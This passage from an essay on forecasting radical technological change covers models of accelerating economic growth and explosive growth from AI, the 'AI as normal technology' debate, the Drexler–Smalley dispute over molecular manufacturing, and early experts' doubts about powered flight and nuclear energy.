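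The forecast also depends heavily on the formula. Hanson fitted a plain sum of four exponentials as well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode version, so the two fit the data about equally well. But the four-mode version implies a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years, which means that much of the apparent precision of "9 to 16 days" comes from the choice of formula.

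The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years and explained the difference by a long transition that was only half complete. His formula implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year by 2020. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The two writers measure output somewhat differently, but that probably explains only part of the gap. If we start from the 15-year doubling time instead, the same method predicts that the next mode will double output every three weeks to three months.

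Errors in the oldest population figures have a limited effect on the forecast. If there were 100,000 people two million years ago instead of 10,000, the economy would have doubled roughly every 370,000 years in the hunting mode, and the speed-up to farming would be about 410 times. The forecast would still be in days. Its main weakness is that it rests on so few past transitions, and better archaeology could not fix that.

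In May 2000, Hanson wrote that a dramatic change within a century was "hard to escape" for anyone who took the model seriously. By December, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, which describes the evidence better.

### Smooth acceleration

Growth might also have accelerated continuously, with no separate modes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) gave a reason to expect this. He assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to population, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until income is back near subsistence. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its size. For example, if 200 million people increase by 0.1% a year, 400 million increase by 0.2%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population would reach infinity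 at a definite date.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated, evidently as a joke, that on past trends the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown, because people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer.

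Kremer's most interesting test compares separated regions, so it does not need a long series of ancient figures. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. Around 1500, the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, fire-making and other Australian technologies, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculated that the four regions still inhabited had only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in technology by order of size through luck.

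The size of the American population is very uncertain. Guinnane cites estimates from 1.2 to 18 million for the land north of Mexico alone. But even if Kremer's figure for the Americas were ten times higher, they would still be less densely populated than the Old World. More seriously, the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and a handful of cases is too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of population size.

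Roodman extended the idea from population to output, starting in 10,000 BC, and included random shocks such as plagues and wars. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, which he estimated at about 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. His median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Because infinite output is impossible, he took the result as a sign that the model breaks down under extreme conditions and that the economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy could deplete, the simulated boom ended in collapse.

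Roodman also reported where his model fits badly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and projected forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of his simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given what came before, and output since 1990 has been unusually low. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break in the trend, and recent growth has been slower than smooth acceleration would imply.

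### The dispute over the data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough critique of the acceleration view. Garfinkel traced the population figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data, including studies that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. The better-grounded series were at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single transition explained the evidence at least as well as a long trend of acceleration.

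The trend is fragile enough that an error in one population estimate could reverse it. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by about 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, an error of a factor of 1.5, then growth slowed from about 0.04% a year before that date to about 0.03% after it.

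Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in his reply that these data were mostly unreliable, but he did not think the argument favoured separate modes. A model with three modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also pointed out that growth accelerated after 1500, the period with the best data. Roodman, replying in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, conceded that the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add little to verbal argument. He was open to the idea that growth rose in episodes, but noted that Hanson's episodes also lead to a forecast of extremely rapid growth.

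Whether growth rose in distinct modes or accelerated smoothly therefore matters less for the future than the long dispute suggests. Karnofsky observed in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that, on either view, the modern period is far shorter than the earlier ones and its growth much faster. This is good evidence against treating 3% growth as a law of nature. But we cannot infer from one well-documented rise whether there will be another, and Garfinkel's single transition could be the last. A forecast needs to explain what would cause growth to rise again.

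### Growth if machines replace workers

Kremer's feedback loop weakened when richer people stopped having more children, because extra output no longer led to more people who could come up with new ideas. AI could restore the loop, since the owners of AI systems can spend their income on more of them. Tom Davidson developed this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the funder Coefficient Giving. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double output in about 2.6 years. His later work on AI research supplied some of the estimates of *r*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu presented similar models in 2023.

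In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there are too few people to work with it. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears. Suppose an AI worker costs as much to build as it produces in a year, and its owner reinvests half of its output in building more. The number of AI workers then grows by 50% a year, before allowing for wear. If each one cost ten years of output, the rate would be only 5%. For replacing labour to cause explosive growth, the replacements must therefore also be cheap relative to what they produce.

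Research can strengthen the effect. In an example of Roodman's, labour, capital and skills all double, which doubles output from 1 to 2, and technology also doubles, which raises output to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input, including technology, grows from 2 to 6 in the next period, and output rises ninefold to 36.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on "knife edge conditions". If output is proportional to capital raised to a power α, growth eventually slows whenever α is even slightly below 1. That is correct, but the slowdown can be very gradual. With α = 0.95, growth that begins at 50% a year is still about 35% after capital has increased a thousandfold. The objection therefore rules out infinite growth, which nobody expects, but not a long period of explosive growth. It becomes much stronger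 if AI cannot replace some essential input, such as land, energy or human approval, because α could then be well below 1.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested whether computing was on course to take over the economy. If it were, productivity growth should be speeding up and spending should be shifting towards information technology. He found that most of the expected signs were absent and concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are evidence about computers in general but only weak evidence about systems that can do a researcher's work.

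Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks for which he estimated firms could profitably use AI in that period, about 4.6%, by average cost savings of about 14%. His result is far smaller than Davidson's mainly because he assumes AI will do a much smaller share of work. Davidson asked what would happen if AI did nearly everything, while Acemoglu estimated the effect of existing tools on existing tasks and left out any effect of AI on research. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a poor guide to a world in which AI can do most jobs, but the models of explosive growth provide no evidence that such a world is close.

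### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that AI will change the economy gradually, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not mean that AI's effects will be small. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they say that both utopian and dystopian writing treat AI as "akin to a separate species", and they reject that view. They therefore deny that AI will bring a species-level event at all, as well as disputing its date.

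They separate three processes in their argument about speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion is the spread of those products, together with the changes in work and organisation that make them useful. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stressed the large gap between models and products, and said that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. For example, a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do most of a lawyer's daily work.

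Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades in work where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because one sign it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also note that factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

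The rest of the essay is about controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that people can limit AI systems' power even if they cannot limit their intelligence. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, using methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They would rather prepare society to absorb harm from many sources, which they call resilience, than keep AI in the hands of a few companies. A review on the legal website Jotwell praised the phrase "normal technology" but predicted that people would misinterpret it.

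Their evidence on adoption came from an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The survey supports their distinction between trying a product and reorganising work around it, but it covers tools that are now two years old.

In later posts in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no threshold of capability would bring sudden effects, and asked whether AI might slow science by increasing the number of papers without increasing progress. That November, they signed a joint statement with several people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and who expect rapid change. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that a system able to do so would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore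 about whether and when such systems will exist, which can't be determined from the history of electricity.

The writer Scott Alexander had already replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing among other things that AI spreads faster than older technologies because people can start using it at work without waiting for their institutions. This argument is strong for writing and programming, where a worker needs only a computer and an account, but weaker for surgery or power stations, where someone who acts without permission may lose a licence. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, repeats several of his points with another year of evidence.

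AI tools can spread fastest at AI companies, because their staff understand the tools and few outside rules govern how they write software. Anthropic switched to mostly AI-written code in less than two years, much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but the company has seen no lasting doubling of its pace. This is evidence against the idea that adoption must take decades everywhere, but it supports the claim that output rises much less than use.

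Diffusion could also matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor think if new firms run mostly by AI outgrow existing institutions instead of waiting for them to change. Christiano described such a path in his reply to Garfinkel. An automated sector that makes up 1% of the world economy and doubles every year would add about one percentage point to world growth in its first year, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary boom. Three or four years later, when it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add about ten points a year. Such firms would still need land, electricity, customers and permits, which older institutions largely control. But if the firms could get these, people watching world growth figures would have only a few years' warning.

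## Nanotechnology as a documented case of a large claim set aside

The dispute over AI is unresolved, so nobody can yet check who judged it well. Claims about molecular manufacturing are older and similarly large. Scientists argued about them in print between 2001 and 2006, and most set them aside. Readers can now compare those arguments with twenty years of later research.

Eric Drexler first made the case in a scientific journal while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) began with proteins, which already serve as molecular machines in living cells. He argued that if chemists learned to design new proteins, they could make machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, then use those machines to build devices to atomic specifications. Nobody could yet predict how a natural protein folds, but a designer could choose sequences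 whose folding was easy to predict. In a comment added in 1988, he noted that protein design had made substantial progress compared with predicting how natural proteins fold.

*Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea to general readers. Its central device is the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of it as a box, smaller than a cell, with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a tape of bumpy molecules controls its movements, and each piece bonds to the growing structure on contact. Drexler thought such machines could bring great wealth, far longer lives and settlements in space. He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines both threatened life on Earth.

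In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler described a desktop factory that could make a kilogram of product in about an hour. Its smallest machines join molecules into blocks, and successively larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, a scheme he called convergent assembly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes his example of a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces. Ten such stages are enough to reach single molecules, because 1,000 to the tenth power is more than the number of atoms in a car.

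### The replication arithmetic

An assembler working alone could not make anything large enough to see. At Drexler's rate of a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to put together one gram of carbon. He therefore proposed that assemblers first build more assemblers.

Eric Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, most of them in a simple computer, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours allows 36 rounds of copying. Because every copy also makes copies, the number of machines would double each round, and one machine would become 2^36, or about 69 billion.

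If the machines are mostly carbon, all 69 billion weigh about 1.4 milligrams. At the same rate they would weigh a tonne after 18 hours and as much as the Earth after 38. Drexler pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before that. The calculation depends on several other assumptions too, and the result is very sensitive to some of them:

| Assumption | Working machines after ten hours |
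|---|---|
| A copy takes 1,000 seconds and every copy works | 69 billion |
| A copy takes 1,000 seconds and half of the copies work | 2.2 million |
| A copy takes 10,000 seconds and every copy works | 8 |
| A copy takes 100,000 seconds | 1 |

The last row comes from a real proposal, J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, which describes a simple design that would need about 28 hours to copy itself. Producing enough machines to make large objects would take 60 generations, or 69 days. That would be extraordinarily fast for a factory, but would still leave people time to notice and respond.

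Errors matter because each machine has so many parts. An arm that misplaces one atom in a million would leave about a thousand mistakes in a billion-atom copy. Drexler proposed including spare parts so that a machine could work despite some faults, but spare parts also take time to build.

The machines also need energy and must get rid of heat. If making a kilogram of copies releases ten megajoules, about a third of the heat from burning a kilogram of coal, then a kilogram of machines that copies itself every 1,000 seconds gives off ten kilowatts. That is as much as several electric kettles, and the machines would soon overheat without cooling.

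The danger depends most on the assumption about materials. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and a later version described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also sits in a special chemical bath. A machine loose in a field would have to find its materials, break them down and sort them, which would require more parts and more energy. Bacteria can do all this, and in good conditions they copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's machine. They don't cover the Earth because their food runs out and other organisms eat them. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that self-copying factories could multiply very quickly if people supplied the materials, but it does not show that escaped machines could consume the living world.

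### How chemists and funders took over the word

Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in 1986, and others soon used it for something else. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the word through interviews, newspapers, congressional hearings and the journal *Science*. They found that by October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory was offering money for nanotechnology defined by size alone, from 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so a chemist could do nanotechnology without believing in assemblers.

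For about a decade, the two groups mixed. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to explain the benefits and dangers of molecular manufacturing. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, gave talks at its conferences in 1995 and 1997. He later said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his work in the field.

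Physicists and chemists then had a financial reason to adopt the word "nanotechnology". In the late 1990s, the American budget for medical research grew fast while budgets for physics and chemistry stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a national nanotechnology programme was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. A physicist told them that researchers seeking the money had hyped the field "way beyond Drexler". President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and public funding in the United States and Europe grew tenfold over the next five years.

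The historian Patrick McCray gives Drexler a similar place in *The Visioneers*, his history of people who did engineering studies and promoted a technological future. They created much of the interest that later benefited more conventional researchers. In *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) noted that enthusiasts called nanotechnology both revolutionary and nothing new. Both descriptions were useful because the first attracted funders and the second calmed people who worried about safety.

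### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had used the term "gray goo" for runaway replicators that consume everything around them. Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy brought this fear to a much larger audience with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily accuse him of being hostile to technology. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products might copy themselves, and that people should give up some lines of research. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a company's desert plant, reproduces and hunts people.

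In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, under headlines about grey goo. He wrote the next year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He wanted more attention to ordinary risks. Because the newspapers had attributed the most extreme version of the fear to him, scientists who responded to that version did not address his actual concerns.

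Granqvist and Laurila found that researchers, who had recently seen a public backlash against genetically modified food in Europe, feared the same for nanotechnology. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reported that Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support. Smalley's evidence came from essays that hundreds of pupils near Houston had written on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". He read the 30 best, and nearly half of them assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. That sample is small and selected, but it shows that the idea had reached teenagers. Budgets kept growing in those years, so the feared loss of funding did not happen. However, researchers with grants now had good reason to keep away from Drexler.

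### What Smalley and Drexler argued

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He gave two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** To put one atom in place, a machine must also control the atoms around it, which takes several fingers. The fingers are made of atoms too, and there isn't enough room for them.
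- **Sticky fingers.** The atom may bond to the finger that carries it and fail to come off in the right place.

The Foresight Institute quotes Smalley as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds to neighbouring atoms. A tool would release its load by breaking the bond between them. In one reaction he illustrated, a tool pushes a reactive carbon group into another molecule, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls away to break the last, leaving carbon behind.

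An experiment that year weakened the simplest form of the sticky-fingers objection. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. They worked on one atom at a time at very low temperature, so they did not show that a machine could do this quickly or reliably.

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's weekly magazine, printed the open letter that December along with three more letters. In his first reply, Smalley said that the fingers argument also applied to larger building blocks, since a molecule has more than one atom to control. Drexler's point about bonds answers this well. Chemists routinely make molecules react without holding each atom, and the bonds mostly keep the atoms in place.

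Drexler had cited enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that build proteins in cells, as proof that precise assembly is possible without fingers. Smalley replied that these work only in water, so a machine that used them could never make steel, silicon or the other materials modern technology needs. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect and repair damage.

Smalley's argument about water was the weakest in the exchange. In the 1980s, the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown that many enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. Drexler also did not intend to use enzymes, and he pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them. In a factory, conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together instead of a liquid, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could serve some of the functions of a solvent.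 Computer control and spare machinery would deal with damage and errors. In a letter the following June, reported in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he said that scientists had endorsed Smalley's conclusion but that none had been willing to endorse the claim about water.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. Two molecules that meet can react in many ways, and the atoms have to follow one particular path to give the desired product. He accepted that a robot arm could push molecules together and cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. An enzyme surrounds the reactants and controls their motion in many directions at once, while an arm controls it in only a few. He expected the reactions that an arm could perform reliably to make "a very, very short list".

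Neither man could show how long the list was. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second as reliably as a computer's switches, but he had not measured this. Smalley gave no estimate of how often a reaction would go wrong. Even a short list might be enough if it included what the machines needed to build their own parts. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle calculated that nine kinds of tool and 65 sequences of reactions could build diamond structures and the tools themselves. If those sequences work in practice, Smalley's conclusion could be wrong even if he was right about the length of the list.

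At the end of the exchange, Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working plan as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which does not follow. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, wrote in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That was partly because few chemists had examined his calculations closely.

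The format probably made agreement harder. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine and others like it recruited the two men to turn many separate uncertainties into a contest between two camps. Readers saw a dispute about whether assemblers are possible, with very little about which reactions work, how often they fail and what they cost.

### Laws and official reports

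Congress came close to ordering an independent study of molecular manufacturing. An early version of the 2003 nanotechnology act included one, but the final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form a pattern by themselves. This was already known to be possible. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, said that legitimate scientists had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

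The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and discussed grey goo only in a short annex. It concentrated on nanoparticles, the very small grains that companies were already putting into products, because some might be toxic. These priorities made sense for regulators because the products were already in use and self-replicating machines did not exist.

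Drexler changed his position on replicators in the same year. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that operate and copy themselves in the open. A factory fixed to a desk and fed with special chemicals could do the work and could not escape. They thought governments should ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator, and they worried more about new weapons than about accidents. *Nanosystems* had already described such factories in 1992, so the change was mostly one of emphasis, but it came eighteen years after the book that made replicators famous. The change did not affect the economic claim. If a factory can make its own weight in products in an hour, and those products can include more factories, one factory can become 1,024 in ten hours.

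The most careful assessment is the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), written to answer the question in the 2003 act. The committee quickly agreed that self-assembly works, then chose to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped. It explained that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so products with more parts are more likely to be faulty, until almost none work. Cells and factories avoid this by sorting parts and correcting errors. Drexler's systems would have to do the same at very high speed, with very few errors and hardly any wasted energy.

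The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental support for many key ideas. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what the systems could ultimately do. This is a much weaker objection than Smalley's. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers vindicated 54 years later with the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

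Scientists from several American government laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Idaho, helped write the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007). The physicist Richard Jones of Sheffield also took part. In *Soft Machines* (2004), he had argued that the flexible machinery of cells is better suited than rigid gears and arms to constant jostling by molecules and strong forces between surfaces. Chemists' rejection of Drexler was therefore never complete, and some of his better-informed critics were willing to work on the problem.

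### Atomically precise construction by 2026

Chemists have made the most progress on the approach Drexler proposed in 1981, which was to design new proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing such proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for using AI to predict how proteins fold. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported computer-designed enzymes that speed up a multistep reaction. But designed proteins are not yet assemblers. They mostly work in liquid, as natural proteins do, and each performs a narrow task.

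Progress with hard materials has been slower. Researchers in Australia had placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon by the time the National Research Council wrote its report. In December 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described a small quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms placed in silicon by similar methods. These methods build usefully at the scale of atoms, but they require a large laboratory instrument to make a handful of features. In 2006 the council's committee calculated that industrial chipmaking would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years if the smallest feature kept halving every five years.

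Only a few groups have tried Drexler's kind of chemistry directly. Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham received a five-year British grant in 2008 to test whether diamond could be built mechanically. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by force alone, but built no diamond. The Foresight Institute has offered a $250,000 prize since 1996 for major advances towards molecular manufacturing, and nobody is known to have won it. As of October 2026, nobody is known to have built an assembler or desktop factory of the kind Drexler described, or a machine that could copy itself by placing molecules.

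### Whether the dismissal was a mistake

Smalley's claim that such machines are impossible went beyond his evidence. His fingers objection did not apply to what Drexler had proposed, his statement about water was false as a general rule, and the National Research Council committee did not endorse either. Smalley himself had said, as Drexler reminded him, that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong, and that one who calls it possible is probably underestimating how long it will take. Drexler does seem to have underestimated how long his machines would take.

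The practical judgement was much better. A funder in 2003 who wanted results within ten or twenty years was right to pay for nanotubes and medical sensors, since nobody has yet demonstrated even the set of reliable reactions that a molecular factory would need. The lack of results is weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, because few people tried. Drexler said in 2003 that the goal required a coordinated engineering programme, and no government has organised one. But a line of research that produces good early results usually attracts researchers without a national programme, and this one attracted few.

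Scientists also had better grounds for rejecting grey goo than for rejecting molecular manufacturing. By 2004 Drexler agreed that free-living replicators were unnecessary and would be hard to build. Many people who rejected grey goo also rejected molecular manufacturing, although it doesn't depend on grey goo and would matter a great deal to economies and armies if it worked. Smalley did this in his last letter, where he ended an argument about chemistry by promising children that there would be no monster.

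Removing the feasibility study is the hardest part of the dismissal to defend. Federal spending on nanotechnology was on course to pass $1 billion a year, some of it justified in Congress by Drexler's vision, and a study would have cost very little by comparison. If most chemists were right, the study would have strengthened their case. The 2006 committee partly made up for this by widening its own question, but it gave the subject only part of one chapter, and the experimental programme it recommended remained small.

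## Case histories of technologies that experts underestimated

Nobody yet knows whether the chemists who rejected molecular manufacturing are right, but some well-qualified experts who doubted powered flight, nuclear energy and space travel were wrong. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used these three cases in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* to distinguish two ways in which such judgements fail. In a failure of nerve, a person has the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, a person reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. Other people can catch a failure of nerve at the time because they have the same facts, while a failure of imagination usually becomes clear only after the discovery.

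### Powered flight

Simon Newcomb was one of the best-known American astronomers of his day. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), he did not say outright that a flying machine was impossible, but he argued that one able to carry even a single man "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's main reason was a rule of geometry. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area to hold it up. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and he expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it could carry nothing heavier than an insect.

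His geometry was right, but he left speed out of the comparison. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. If its ratio of lift to drag stays the same, it needs about 11 times the power for 8 times the weight. An engine with 41% more power per kilogram would make up the difference, and builders of petrol engines were making much larger gains.

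Newcomb also described the metal he wanted. A sheet of it twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium is only slightly too heavy, but no metal is that stiff. The Wright brothers did not need one because they stiffened their 1903 aircraft by bracing two cloth-covered wings with struts and wires, much as engineers brace a bridge.

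Some of the evidence against Newcomb was already in print. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre in 1896. He described the work in the same magazine, *McClure's*, and claimed to have demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" (reprinted by the Library of America, 2013).

In October 1903 Newcomb also argued that an aeroplane could not land safely, because speed alone holds it up and a pilot who slowed down would fall "a dead mass" (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights had landed hundreds in 1902. A pilot can slow down safely just above the ground by tilting the wings upwards, because the aircraft then has to stay up for only a few more seconds.

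Clarke called Newcomb's mistake a failure of nerve, and the published gliding record supports him. But Newcomb did not lack imagination. In the same 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let them fly between continents. His mistake was to underestimate what engineers could do with the physics they already had.

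Newcomb was still sceptical in September 1908, nearly five years after the first flight, according to *The Limits of Flight* (1908) in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion. In 1911, after the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* cited Newcomb's earlier claim that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

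On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-sized flying machine fell into the Potomac river with its pilot, Charles Manly. Two days later, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* argued that if a bird takes a thousand years to perfect rudimentary wings, or ten thousand to grow them from nothing, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. It gave birds the advantage because they try to fly, while a machine is passive matter. This overlooks the machine's designer, who can also try, and can try again much faster than a species can. In late 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel within a few months.

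The Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk on 17 December 1903, 69 days after the editorial. The editorial is mocking throughout, so its estimate of millions of years is closer to a joke than a forecast, and no expert had endorsed it. Other journalists disagreed at the time. The magazine article *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* regretted the mockery and pointed out that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

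Wilbur Wright's own forecast is more instructive, because he knew the problem better than almost anyone. In a November 1908 speech reproduced by Great Aviation Quotes, he admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Also in 1901, in a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, he said that wings and engines were already good enough, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved balance and steering. He was right about the remaining problem, which he and Orville solved the next year, but his estimate of the time was wrong by a factor of about 25. He was recalling that estimate seven years later, in a speech where modesty suited the occasion, but it suggests that an engineer can know exactly which problem is left without knowing how long it will take to solve.

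Many people still doubted the Wright brothers after 1903. *They Wouldn't Believe* partly blames Newcomb, because readers trusted a famous scientist over two bicycle makers who had not been to college. In August 1908, the French aviation patron Ernest Archdeacon was still telling spectators what was wrong with the Wright design as Wilbur prepared to fly it, according to Dayton History Books. The brothers had made such doubts easier by not flying between October 1905 and May 1908, while they tried to sell a machine they would not show buyers in advance. When reporters watched them fly in May 1908, *Scientific American* wrote that there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

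### Nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus, so his opinion of its practical value carried great weight. He gave that opinion at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but reports differ on how categorical he was. According to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of "these atoms" was talking moonshine. *Nature*'s account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), says he warned that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". A 1939 biography says he added that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use, while another version limits the remark to the means and knowledge then available. The strongest version appeared in New Zealand, where the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) printed a cable from London saying that experiments had already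 proved the hope to be moonshine.

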